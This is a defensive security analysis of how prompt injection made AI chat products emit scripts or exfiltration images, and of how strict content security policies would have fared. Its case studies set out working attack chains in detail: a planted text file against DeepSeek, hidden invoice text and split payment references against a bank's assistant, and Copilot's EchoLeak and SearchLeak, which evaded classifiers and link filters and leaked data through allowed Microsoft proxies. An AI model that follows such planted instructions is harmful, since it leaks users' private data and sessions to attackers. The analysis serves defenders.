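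Reusing a nonce has much the same effect. If a server stores a page and sends the same copy to everyone, an attacker can visit the site, read the nonce and put it in the planted text, so the model only has to copy it.

An attacker who doesn't know the nonce may still be able to use it. W3C describes an attack that inserts an unfinished script tag just before one of the site's own scripts, so that the browser reads the two tags as one, with the attacker's address and the site's nonce. The specification includes a check for this, but W3C also gives a variation that the check can't catch, because HTML's parsing rules discard the evidence before the check runs. The attack requires a server that inserts raw text into the page, so a sanitiser that outputs only complete elements should prevent it.

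### Approved scripts that run the model's text

The site's own scripts are the hardest part to get right, because the browser already allows them to run. If one of them turns part of a reply into code, the policy may not block that code. A script can do this by passing text from the reply to `eval` or by creating a script element whose address comes from the reply.

It can also happen inside a third-party library. A script element that enters the page through `innerHTML` doesn't run, whatever the policy. Some libraries work around this by recreating the script elements in new HTML with `createElement`. Under `'strict-dynamic'`, the browser accepts the copies because a trusted script made them. Policy A would then allow a script that the table lists as blocked.

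Other frameworks look for expressions in the page's HTML and evaluate them. Attackers can write harmful expressions that the browser treats as ordinary text. Some of these frameworks have their own interpreter and can run the expressions without `eval`, so forbidding `eval` doesn't stop the attack.

A chat product is more exposed to these problems than a simple comment page because its scripts do more with the text they receive. They may convert Markdown, colour code samples and draw diagrams, and text can become code at any of these steps. Some products also run model-written code on purpose, and browser agents can run it in pages that belong to other sites. W3C tells browsers not to let a page's policy interfere with extensions, so an assistant that works as a browser extension may be able to do things in the page that the policy would otherwise forbid.

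### Trusted Types and the Sanitizer API

Trusted Types is a browser feature that limits how a page's own scripts can turn text into HTML or code. A site switches it on with another directive in its policy, `require-trusted-types-for 'script'`. The browser then rejects ordinary strings wherever a script tries to use them as HTML, code or the address of a script file. The script first has to pass the string through a function the developers have defined, which returns an object the browser accepts.

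In a chat page, assigning a reply straight to `innerHTML` would cause an error, so the developer would have to pass it through the approved function, which could run a sanitiser. The security team can then review a few functions instead of searching the whole program for code that handles HTML. Trusted Types also covers `eval` and the addresses of scripts made with `createElement`, which a nonce policy with `'strict-dynamic'` leaves developers to check.

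Under Trusted Types, the browser checks only that text went through a policy function, so a function that returns its input unchanged passes the check without making the text any safer. Trusted Types also can't help with a framework that interprets expressions itself, because the browser never receives those expressions as code.

Every major browser now supports the feature. According to Chromium's compatibility data, Chrome has supported it since version 83, Safari since version 26 and Firefox since version 148. Firefox was the last to add it, so Web platform features explorer's *February 2026 release notes* (2026) list it as newly available.

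The browser's built-in Sanitizer API gives developers a safe alternative to `innerHTML`. Its main method, `setHTML`, cleans a string of HTML and inserts it in one step. According to MDN's *Element* reference page, `setHTML` always removes scripts, frames, plug-in elements and event handlers, even if the developer's settings would keep them.

*Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, by Mozilla's Frederik Braun, compares `setHTML()` with the older approach, in which a library such as DOMPurify returns a cleaned string and the page assigns it to `innerHTML`. The browser then parses the HTML again, possibly in a different part of the page where different rules apply. A string that was harmless the first time may produce different markup the second time. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists avoiding this double parsing among the design's aims.

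Mozilla points out that a site can combine the two features by permitting `setHTML` and using Trusted Types to block the unsafe ways of inserting HTML, often without writing any approved functions. If a developer later added an `innerHTML` assignment, the browser would block it.

Support for `setHTML` is less complete. Firefox had it first, and Chrome added it in version 146, which Chrome for Developers (2026) announced on March 10, 2026. Edge 146 also has it, but web.dev's browser support table showed no support in Safari as of August 2026. A product with users on iPhones therefore still needs a library to sanitize HTML. If the product falls back to plain `innerHTML` where `setHTML` is missing, the HTML those users receive isn't sanitized.

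Neither feature replaces `img-src`, because a sanitiser that allows images also keeps the attacker's images, and Trusted Types accepts its output. Both features also act only on HTML that a script inserts. When a user reopens an old conversation, the server may send the saved replies as part of the page itself, so protection depends on the server's own sanitiser and the content security policy.

### What sites have deployed

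The current meaning of "strict" goes back to *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), a study of policies that approved scripts by host. Lukas Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google examined about 26,000 different policies from across the web and found that attackers could get around nearly 95% of those that tried to restrict scripts. Many policies allowed inline code, and many others approved hosts that served scripts an attacker could use. Of the 15 hosts that sites most often approved for scripts, 14 served such scripts.

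A large host may offer thousands of files, and an attacker needs only one unsafe file to bypass a policy that trusts the host. Some hosts returned data inside a function call that the visitor could choose, so an attacker could write a script and have the trusted host deliver it. Others stored old copies of AngularJS, a framework that runs expressions it finds in the page. The researchers proposed approving scripts by nonce and adding `'strict-dynamic'`, which became the basis of Policy A. Their proposal does not restrict images because they were trying to stop cross-site scripting.

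Few sites appear to have followed this advice. HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls millions of sites, found a content security policy on 21.9% of sites in its newest survey (*Security*, a chapter of its 2025 Web Almanac), up from 18.5% a year earlier. Most of these sites use the policy for purposes unrelated to injected scripts, such as switching to encrypted connections or preventing other sites from embedding their pages. Three quarters of the headers were 86 bytes or shorter, which is too short to contain Policy A, since it takes about 95 bytes with a nonce of the recommended length.

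Among policies with a script directive, 92% included `'unsafe-inline'` and 77% included `'unsafe-eval'`. About 20% had a nonce and about 10% had `'strict-dynamic'`. A nonce cancels `'unsafe-inline'`, but even if every policy with a nonce also included `'unsafe-inline'`, about 72% would have `'unsafe-inline'` and no nonce, so only a hash could cancel it. Unless hashes are much more common than nonces, most sites with script rules still let injected scripts run.

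Report URI, which sells a service for collecting violation reports, published a more recent count in *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026). It analysed 170,057 policies from a June 2026 crawl of the top million sites. The number of sites with a policy had more than doubled since 2022. Of these policies, 46.8% contained `'unsafe-inline'`, 24.7% a nonce and 1.6% `'strict-dynamic'`. These percentages include policies with no rules for scripts, so they can't be compared directly with HTTP Archive's figures.

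The two surveys differ widely on how often policies require Trusted Types. Report URI found only 318 that did, or 0.2%. HTTP Archive found the same policy requiring it, with the same reporting address, in 12% of the headers it collected from mobile pages, and couldn't explain why it was so common. The identical wording suggests that a single service accounts for most of these headers, rather than thousands of developers adopting the feature independently.

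HTTP Archive's crawler doesn't log in to sites, so its figures leave out the pages where an office assistant displays its replies and where a user's private correspondence is most likely to be in the model's context.

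## DeepSeek's chat and a bank's assistant, where injected scripts ran

DeepSeek's chat and the AI assistant of a European business bank show their replies on logged-in pages that HTTP Archive's crawler doesn't reach. Security researchers got the models in both products to write markup containing a script, and both pages ran it. The researchers were testing their own accounts, and both companies fixed the flaws within days of hearing about them.

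### How a text file exposed a DeepSeek session

In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Lite, and Johann Rehberger tried it in the company's web chat. He recounts in Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* that he began by asking for a bulleted list of well-known XSS payloads, which testers use to check whether a site runs code that it should display as text. He typed no markup himself, but the model wrote out the list and the page ran some of it, including code from a frame, an element that embeds one page inside another.

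So far Rehberger had attacked only his own account. To attack someone else's, he needed a way to get text that the user hadn't written to the model, and DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis. He also looked for something to steal, and found that DeepSeek kept the user's session token in the browser's local storage, where any script with the page's origin can read it. A web application usually gives the browser this string at login to prove who the user is on each later request. The token alone was enough to take over a session.

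His attack then worked like this:

1. The victim uploads a text file that somebody else wrote. It contains a Base64 string and asks the model to decode the string and write only the result.
2. The model decodes the string, which turns out to be an HTML frame, and writes the frame in its reply.
3. The chat page passes the reply to the browser's HTML parser, which creates the frame.
4. The frame has a `javascript:` address, so the browser runs the code in the address instead of fetching a page. The code runs with the chat page's origin.
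5. The code reads the token from local storage, along with any cookies that scripts may read.

The file also told the model not to format its answer as code. Chat products display code samples as text, so a frame inside a code sample would have done nothing. Rehberger encoded the frame because firewalls and models often reject obvious attack code. The encoding may not have been necessary here, since his first test had worked without it.

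The demonstration only displayed the token on the victim's own screen. Rehberger didn't have the script send it anywhere, but noted that this would be easy to add. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) retells the case as if the script had sent the token to the attacker.

Rehberger found no address for security reports, so he reported the flaw through the chat's contact form. He and DeepSeek exchanged a few messages, and the company fixed the flaw a day later. He doesn't describe in his post what the company changed.

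The same chat had at least one other flaw of this kind. N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown*, an undated post by a small group of security researchers, describes a Markdown link with code in its address. DeepSeek's renderer converted it to an HTML link without checking the address, so the code could run. This was less dangerous than the frame because the user had to click the link, generally while holding down the Control key. DeepSeek fixed it by sanitising the Markdown. A public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), concerns a separate preview domain rather than the chat page.

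### Whether DeepSeek had a content security policy

In his post, Rehberger doesn't say whether DeepSeek sent a content security policy. But a strict policy, if enforced, would have blocked the attack. Under W3C's rules, the browser runs code in a `javascript:` address only if every policy in force on the page allows inline script.

DeepSeek may have sent no policy, a policy with no rules for scripts, one that allowed `'unsafe-inline'`, or one in report-only mode. The user would have been equally exposed in each case.

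McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), who work for Preamble, which has a patent on defences against prompt injection, explain the case differently. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, they argue that CSP fails against such attacks because its filters "whitelist AI-generated content as trusted". W3C's standard contains no such rule, and a policy can't single out text that came from a model. A site that uses `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce or hash lets a model's scripts run, along with anyone else's. The DeepSeek case is therefore evidence of a missing or weak policy, and it doesn't show that a strict one would have failed.

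### DeepSeek's chat under policies A and B

If DeepSeek's page had enforced Policy A, the standard strict policy described earlier, the model would still have followed the file's instructions, and the frame would still have entered the page. But the browser would have checked the frame's address against `script-src` and refused to run the code, so the user would have seen an empty frame.

Policy B has the same script rule, so it would have stopped the attack at the same point. Its `frame-src 'none'` line would not have affected this frame, because that directive restricts the pages that frames fetch, and a `javascript:` address fetches nothing. The line would block a framed page from the attacker's own server, such as a fake login form. Policy A would allow that page, but the same-origin policy would prevent it from reading DeepSeek's token.

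Images could not have leaked the token under either policy. The token was in the browser's storage, not the model's context, so the model could not have written it into an image's address. The context did contain the conversation and any uploaded files. Under Policy A, an image could have sent those to the attacker if DeepSeek's renderer displayed outside images. Under Policy B, the browser would have blocked the image, and the attacker would have had to persuade the user to click a link.

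Policy A would have stopped this payload, but an attacker who knew about the policy would have tried something else. One possibility, described earlier, is a library function that recreates script elements; web.dev gives jQuery's `.html()` as an example. Rehberger's post doesn't show how DeepSeek inserted replies, so we can't tell from it whether such an attack would have worked.

Sites can also make a session token harder to steal by keeping it in a cookie marked `HttpOnly`, which scripts can't read. Local storage has no equivalent setting. Even with `HttpOnly`, an injected script could still act as the user while the page was open.

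### Markup in the name of a payee

The bank case began when a researcher at the security company Positive Security was looking for a transaction in the company's own bank account. The bank, which Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) doesn't name, had introduced a chatbot that could look up customer data and carry out some actions. The researcher asked it to add a beneficiary (someone the customer can pay) and put an HTML image tag in the name. The chatbot repeated the name in its answer, and the page treated the tag as HTML.

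The researcher next tested whether a sanitiser was removing event handlers. An image with an invented handler got through. Something blocked a request containing one of the best-known handlers, but a rarer one from a public list got through, and the page ran its code. This took less than two minutes from the first use of the chatbot. The bank's product seems to have filtered for familiar attacks, whereas a sanitiser such as `setHTML` removes every event handler.

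The researcher took longer to build a payload that was useful to an attacker. When the markup was more complicated, the reply more often contained encoded characters, which the browser displayed as text. The researcher found that a plain image tag at the start made this less likely. The most plausible explanation is that no code in the product reliably encoded replies, and that the model itself sometimes wrote an angle bracket and sometimes its encoded form. If so, an attacker could use the prompt to influence which one the model wrote, as the researcher did.

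The finished payload worked in four steps:

1. The page displays an image with an event handler, which runs without a click.
2. The handler downloads a file from an outside server and runs its text as code.
3. The code sends requests to the bank's server as the logged-in customer.
4. The code sends what it has learned to an outside server.

Positive Security retrieved only the user's email address, but nothing in the page limited the script to that request. The company considered multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, the only remaining protection against actions such as emptying the account. It did not try to bypass that protection.

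### An invoice and two one-cent payments

At this stage an attacker would have had to persuade a customer to paste the markup into their own chat. Positive Security then found two ways to deliver it through material customers receive from others.

The first was a PDF invoice containing white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't see but the model would read. When the user uploaded it and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary named in it, the injected script ran.

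The attack worked only if the assistant repeated the whole name in its answer, so the hidden text had to ask for this. An order addressed to the bank's AI agent was more likely to trigger the bank's safeguards, so the researchers instead described the name as strange and asked to verify it in full. This sounds like a sensible precaution, and it is hard to see how a filter could block such requests without also blocking many honest ones.

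The other route was the reference sent with a bank transfer. An attacker needs only the victim's account number, which many businesses print on their invoices, and the victim doesn't have to open or upload anything. But references in SEPA, the European system for payments in euros, can contain at most 140 characters and no angle brackets, so a reference is very unlikely to deliver a script on an ordinary banking page.

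The researchers used the model to get around both limits. They replaced the forbidden characters with short words in parentheses and split the text between the references of two one-cent payments. The first reference also included instructions for the model to join the two parts and restore the characters. The HTML tag first appeared in the model's reply, so it never passed through the payment system. The researchers also drafted shorter versions that might fit in a single reference.

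This second demonstration is less complete than the first. The researchers were working with a live bank and their company's real account, and were wary of sending many suspicious payments, so they also typed some of the instructions into the user's prompt. They state in their summary that a customer who asks for the month's transactions can trigger the script. The demonstration shows that text from payment references could become a running script, but not that the references were enough without the extra instructions. The invoice is better evidence that an outsider could attack a customer who made an ordinary request.

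### Why the bank first underrated the flaw

Positive Security reported the flaw on July 13, 2026. The bank acknowledged the report two days later, after a reminder. About two and a half hours after that, it said the issue should now be fixed. In a quick retest the same afternoon, the HTML in the assistant's replies always seemed to be encoded.

The bank had first classified the finding as "a reflective vulnerability, scoped only to your user", meaning nobody could use it against other customers. That would have been fair for the first test, in which the customer typed the markup and their own browser ran it. Testers call this self-XSS, which is usually a minor problem.

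The classification was wrong because the person who asks an assistant a question may not have written the text that ends up in the answer. In the invoice attack, the supplier wrote the markup. When the customer made a routine request, the script ran in the customer's session with the customer's rights. Positive Security explained this to the bank and cleared up the misunderstanding.

Bank employees may have been at risk too. During the tests, the bank's system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human support agent. If the agent's software also displayed replies as HTML, the script could have run there with an employee's access, though Positive Security didn't test this.

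### The bank's page under policies A and B

According to Positive Security, no content security policy prevented any step of the attack. The page may have had no policy, or one too weak to block them. The table shows how policies A and B would have treated each step if the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step in the attack | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The event handler runs | Stops it | Stops it |
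| The handler downloads a file from an outside server | Allows it | Stops it |
| The handler runs the file's text with `eval` | Stops it | Stops it |
| The script requests the customer's details from the bank | Allows it | Allows it |
| The script sends the details to an outside server | Allows it | Stops background requests and images, but not a move to a new page |

Either policy would have stopped the attack at its first step. The customer would have seen a broken image, because the plain image tag at the start of the payload pointed to an address on the bank's own site, which even Policy B allows.

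The later rows matter if an attacker finds another way to run a script. The bank can't block requests to its own server, because the page needs them. Policy B would make it harder to send data out, but a script could still send the browser to an outside address that contains the data. Neither policy reliably contains a script once it is running, so most of the protection comes from preventing it from running.

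Policy A would still have allowed several attacks that don't use scripts. When a customer asks for the month's transactions, the product puts them in the model's context. The attacker could then use injected text to tell the model to copy them into the address of an outside image. Policy B would block the image but not a link with the same address.

Under both policies, an attacker could also make the assistant display a false notice, for example that a supplier has changed its account number. Such a notice could be worth more to a thief than a script, because a customer who believed it would make the payment and complete the multi-factor check themselves.

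A content security policy also doesn't limit what the assistant does with its own access. The bank's assistant could add beneficiaries, and a planted instruction might get it to add the attacker's account without any HTML in the page. Positive Security didn't test this either. Preventing it would require checks on the bank's servers.

### A script that reached an administrator

An attacker can also use their own conversation with a model to attack somebody else, if the product lets other people open the conversation. The security company Quarkslab did this during a red-team exercise, a test attack that a client had commissioned on its production system. To protect the client, Quarkslab published the details using an imitation, a medical assistant with invented patients.

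The testers used a tool to send the assistant many prompts and look for odd replies. The assistant would display an image from any URL, which would have let an attacker exfiltrate a summary of a patient's medical data. The testers then got it to write a frame with a `javascript:` URL, as Rehberger had done, and the code ran. Quarkslab attributes this to the lack of a proper CSP. The code could read the session token because its cookie lacked the `HttpOnly` attribute.

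At first the script ran only in the testers' own conversation. But each conversation had a predictable address, and the server didn't check whether the person requesting a conversation owned it. So the testers could send the address to another logged-in user, whose browser would display the saved reply and run the script in that user's session. If an administrator opened the link, the attacker would gain control of the whole platform.

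This was direct prompt injection, since the attackers wrote to the model themselves. A saved reply also makes the attack more reliable, because the model had to write the frame correctly only once and the attackers could keep trying until it did. After that, the page would run the same code for everyone who opened the conversation, without calling the model again.

Policies A and B would both have stopped the frame's code, but the image would still have worked under Policy A. Neither policy would have fixed the missing ownership check, so a user who requested the address of another user's medical conversation could still have read it.

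### Encoding the reply

The bank fixed its flaw by encoding replies, and Quarkslab recommended validation and encoding to its client as the most important fix, ahead of a strict policy and proper access checks. Encoding works regardless of which handler the attacker picks or how the model came to write it. The product's own code has to encode every reply immediately before displaying it, because some of the bank's earlier replies arrived encoded and others didn't, so the product can't rely on that happening beforehand.

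A page that only encodes replies loses their formatting. A product can keep it by encoding the HTML first and converting the Markdown afterwards, so that headings and tables still work but any tags in the reply remain text. But Markdown links and images don't need angle brackets, so they pass through the encoding unchanged, as the link that N45HT used against DeepSeek would have. So the renderer also has to reject link addresses that contain code, as TanStack's does, and the developers have to decide which images to allow.

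The next table compares this method with the two policies, assuming that the renderer doesn't check addresses.

| What the model wrote | Encode HTML, then convert Markdown | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame with code in its address (DeepSeek and Quarkslab's client) | Stops it | Stops the code | Stops the code |
| An image with an event handler (the bank) | Stops it | Stops the code | Stops the code |
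| A Markdown link with code in its address (DeepSeek) | Allows it | Stops the code | Stops the code |
| A Markdown image on an outside server (Quarkslab's client) | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it |

Encoding also blocks some content that the policies allow, such as a login form written in HTML. It doesn't stop a false notice in plain text, which contains no markup to encode.

Encoding is the obvious first step for a company that has just received a report like Positive Security's, because the bank did it in an afternoon. A strict policy usually takes longer to introduce. But DeepSeek's chat had two separate flaws in how it displayed replies, and a strict policy would have stopped injected code from running through either one, even while the company knew about only one of them.

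## Microsoft 365 Copilot, where data left through allowed hosts

A strict policy would have protected DeepSeek's users and the bank's customers from injected scripts. Researchers twice got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without running any script, even though its page limited which hosts images could come from. Each time, the model wrote markup for an image whose address pointed to an allowed Microsoft server, and that server contacted the attacker's server itself.

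The first attack, EchoLeak, began with an email and became public in June 2025. The second, SearchLeak, which began with a link, became public a year later.

### An email that waits for a question

The startup Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is an academic case study from George Washington University that relies on Aim's research.

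The attacker sends the victim an ordinary-looking email from any outside address, and the victim doesn't have to open it. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's account Copilot retrieves the email only when the victim asks about a related subject. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that the victim asks such a question in Aim's demonstration video. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker, but does have to use Copilot.

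Retrieval systems commonly turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and select the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker can't know what the user will ask, and an email about one subject would match few questions. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each headed with a routine office subject such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under every heading. The retrieval system could split the email into pieces, and each would match different questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation.

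The researchers had considered a subtler method, swapping letters for digits or adding random characters, which can change a passage's embedding a great deal while leaving the passage readable to a language model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The phrases "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science" scored higher with the same model. But the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't plan the alterations, and the plain headings worked well enough. Ravia doesn't say how often Copilot retrieved the email.

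### Past the classifier and the link filter

Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. Aim's researchers got past it by addressing the email to its human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. As with the hidden text in the bank's invoice, a filter strict enough to block emails worded this way would probably block many legitimate ones too.

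The email told its reader to find the most sensitive information in the context and put it in a web address. That information could come from the conversation, files and messages Copilot had retrieved, or details such as the user's name. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because an email from outside the company made the model use data from inside it. The email also said that nobody should mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

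The next obstacle was link redaction, which removes links to outside sites from the model's reply. Copilot's filter recognized the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the link's text. It missed Markdown's reference form, in which the address is on its own line and a label connects it to the text. The renderer supported this form and produced a working link.

The filter and the renderer interpreted the same notation differently. Both forms become the same kind of element in HTML, so a filter run after conversion would have had only one form to look for. Microsoft could also have added the reference form to its existing filter, but it would then have had to find every other form the renderer accepted.

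At this stage the attack worked only if the user clicked the link. The researchers next had Copilot write an image, which a browser fetches without a click. Copilot's filter also missed images written in the reference form, so the image's markup reached the page. The browser then refused to request the image because the page's `img-src` directive did not list the attacker's server.

### The Teams address on the host list

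Ravia prints the list as Aim found it. It contains 29 different entries, 11 of which use a wildcard to allow all subdomains. Most belong to Microsoft services such as Bing, SharePoint and Teams. The researchers searched these services for one that would forward a request.

They first found an address in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and building internal sites. Companies run their own SharePoint sites under `sharepoint.com`, and so can an attacker. The star in the list allowed all of these sites. SharePoint's server would fetch an outside address to embed its contents, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

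Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings, had a similar address that required no invitation. SC Media quotes a Microsoft employee who explained that Teams uses it as a proxy to retrieve and store outside images for link previews. A request to the proxy includes a second address as a parameter, and the proxy downloads whatever is at that second address.

The complete attack therefore worked like this:

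1. The user asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's own material.
2. The model writes an image whose address points to Teams. Inside it is the attacker's address, which contains the private text.
3. The browser finds Teams on the list and requests the image.
4. The Teams server requests the attacker's address, and the private text arrives in the attacker's log.

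EchoLeak was only partly new. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral write that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical until EchoLeak, but this overlooks earlier demonstrations on real products such as Bing Chat. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or tightly limited what could leak. EchoLeak needed only an email from the attacker and an everyday question from the user, a difference that matters when judging the risk.

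### A link that carries its own prompt

The security company Varonis found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis researcher Dolev Taler's report, *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026), describes three weaknesses that the attack exploits.

The first was in how the search page opened. A web address can end in parameters, pieces of text that the page reads when it loads, and one of these held the user's search query. Copilot treated this text as a prompt and acted on it immediately. The attacker made a link that used this parameter to tell Copilot to search the mailbox, take the title of an email and put it in the address of an image. The victim only had to click the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop it.

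In EchoLeak, the product could have identified the instructions as coming from an outside email. In SearchLeak, the product submitted the attacker's text as the user's request. Because the model could not distinguish this text from a query the user had written, marking outside documents as untrusted would not have helped, nor would training the model to give the user's words more authority than an email's. A page could instead leave such a query in the search box until the user sends it. This would make the attack harder, although some people would send the query without reading it.

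Varonis had already used this method against the consumer version of Copilot, as *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported that flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the method also worked on the business version, which was supposed to have additional protections.

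### An image that loads before the reply is finished

Copilot's second weakness was a gap between streaming and sanitising. Microsoft had a sound rule for HTML in Copilot's replies: wrap the output in a code block, so that the browser displays any tags as text. But the product applied the rule only when the reply was complete, and it had been displaying the reply since the first words arrived. Things happened in this order:

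1. Copilot streams part of its reply, including a complete image tag.
2. The page passes the tag to the browser's HTML parser, and the browser requests the image.
3. Copilot finishes, and the product wraps the reply in a code block.
4. The image disappears and the user sees only its code, but the browser has already sent the request.

This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two things happens first. The browser would usually request the image before the wrapping was applied, because it could do so as soon as it had the tag, while the wrapping had to wait for the model to finish writing. An attacker could make the gap longer by asking for more text after the image.

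Testers can easily miss this mistake because the finished reply safely displays the tag as text. To see the problem, they would have to watch the page's network requests while the reply was still arriving. Varonis, like Chrome for Developers, advises developers to sanitise output as they render it.

The third weakness was again in the host list, which let the Copilot page load images from every subdomain of `bing.com`. Bing can search by picture when given the picture's address, which its server uses to download the picture and analyse it. Varonis had the model write an image address that pointed to this feature and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the email's title in the path. Varonis classifies this as server-side request forgery, which means making a server send a request the attacker chose.

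A title can be valuable by itself, because some services put login codes in the subject line. Varonis gives a title containing a security code as an example of what the attacker would receive. The company also lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans as possible targets. Copilot could search all of these if the user had access to them, but Varonis's step-by-step example takes only a title.

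### What the browser checked

In both attacks, the browser enforced the policy correctly. Under W3C's standard, a policy covers only what the page fetches or runs. The page fetched an image from Teams or Bing, which the policy allowed. A Microsoft server then made the next request, so the policy did not apply to it.

The table shows three routes by which image requests might reach the attacker's server. An arrow means the computer on the left sends a request to the one on the right.

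| Where the image's address points | First request | Second request | Does the attacker get the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's server | Browser → attacker. The browser checks the host and refuses | None | No |
| An allowed host that redirects the browser | Browser → allowed host. The browser checks the host and permits it | Browser → attacker. The browser checks again and refuses | No |
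| An allowed host that fetches the address itself | Browser → allowed host. The browser checks the host and permits it | Allowed host → attacker. The browser has no part in this request | Yes |

The second row shows why the researchers needed a server that would fetch the address. With a redirect, the allowed host gives the browser another address for the image, and the browser has to request that address itself. Browsers follow redirects for images but check each new address against the policy, although Ravia writes that they don't follow them. A test in the Firefox source code, available on Searchfox, checks that the browser blocks an image when an allowed address redirects it to a forbidden one.

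With a server-side fetch, the browser receives the response from Teams or Bing but no information about where the server got it. The browser's first request contains the attacker's address as a parameter, but a policy's rules compare only the scheme, host, port and path of an address, not its parameters. Checking the parameters wouldn't reveal what the server would do with them. Many harmless addresses contain other addresses, and a server can accept an address in encoded form.

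A company could allow only one folder on a host instead of the whole host. If that folder contained only ordinary image files, this would exclude Bing's picture search. But because of the gap in folder rules described earlier, the browser would still allow a request to a fetching service on the same host if any address in the permitted folder redirected there.

Policy A, the standard strict policy, would have done less than Microsoft's, because it doesn't restrict images. The attacker could have put their own server in the image's address and wouldn't have needed Teams or Bing. Policy B would have stopped both images, because it allows images only from the page's own origin. It would not have stopped the first version of EchoLeak, in which the user clicks a link. It would also have failed if the page's own server had offered a feature like the one in Teams.

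Server-side fetching also makes the attack harder for the victim's company to notice, because its network logs would show an employee's browser requesting an image from Microsoft, which happens all day. If the Teams server fetches the page, as Ravia describes, the attacker sees a request from Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral write that the request might instead come from the victim's own internet address.

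### Severity, fixes and known use

Microsoft rated both flaws "critical", but their scores on the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) differ. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of EchoLeak, lists a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its notice about SearchLeak, gives a score of 6.5.

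The click that SearchLeak requires explains only part of its lower score, though The Next Web gives it as the reason. The US database gave EchoLeak the same ratings that Microsoft later gave SearchLeak, except that EchoLeak required no action from the user. Requiring a click therefore lowers the score by one point, from 7.5 to 6.5. The other 1.8 points come from Microsoft's judgements that EchoLeak affected something beyond the vulnerable component and that it let an attacker alter some data. Microsoft made neither judgement about SearchLeak. It is not obvious why the first should apply to only one of them, since both attacks took data from Copilot's context and sent it out through another Microsoft service.

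The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives the US database's score for SearchLeak as 7.5, but The Next Web says the database's entry shows 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score.

Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Fixing EchoLeak took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 but discovered related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. Aim waited until June 11 to publish. Microsoft said in its notice of June 4, 2026 that it had already fully mitigated SearchLeak, but it did not describe what it changed.

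Nobody is known to have used either attack against real victims. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft also entered "No" under exploitation in its notice about SearchLeak. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, but Microsoft runs the servers that would have passed the data on, so it is best placed to look for traces.

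### Repairing one link at a time

Varonis writes that "each link in the chain is necessary" in SearchLeak. If the query parameter had not acted as a prompt, the attacker's text would not have reached the model. If the product had sanitised the reply in time, the browser would not have tried to load an image. If Bing had not fetched the outside address, the data would have stayed with Microsoft. A company that learns of such a chain can therefore stop it by fixing the easiest link.

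In a July 2025 article on indirect prompt injection, published a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its classifiers and its methods for marking outside text are probabilistic, while it counted its blocks on data leaving through images and certain links as deterministic. Microsoft also wrote that, when someone reports a flaw, it protects against "the general class of issues, including variants". In its Copilot documentation, it similarly says that it removes unnecessary ways for data to leave.

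SearchLeak belongs to the same class as EchoLeak because in both, the model put private text in an image's address and an allowed host forwarded it. The Bing entry that SearchLeak relied on was already on the list that Aim published in June 2025, and Varonis found it still in force a year later. Bing's picture search might not have worked for an attacker in June 2025, but anyone checking the list for hosts that fetch addresses on request could have noticed the entry.

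The next table lists several repairs that Microsoft could have made after EchoLeak and whether each, if it worked as intended, would also have stopped SearchLeak. Microsoft hasn't said which of these it made.

| Repair after EchoLeak | Would it have stopped EchoLeak? | Would it have stopped SearchLeak? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that recognizes Aim's email | Yes | No, because the attack used no email |
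| A filter that recognizes reference-style links and images | Yes | No, because the model wrote an HTML tag and the browser acted on it before the product's final check |
| A Teams proxy that refuses such requests | Yes | No, because the attack used Bing |
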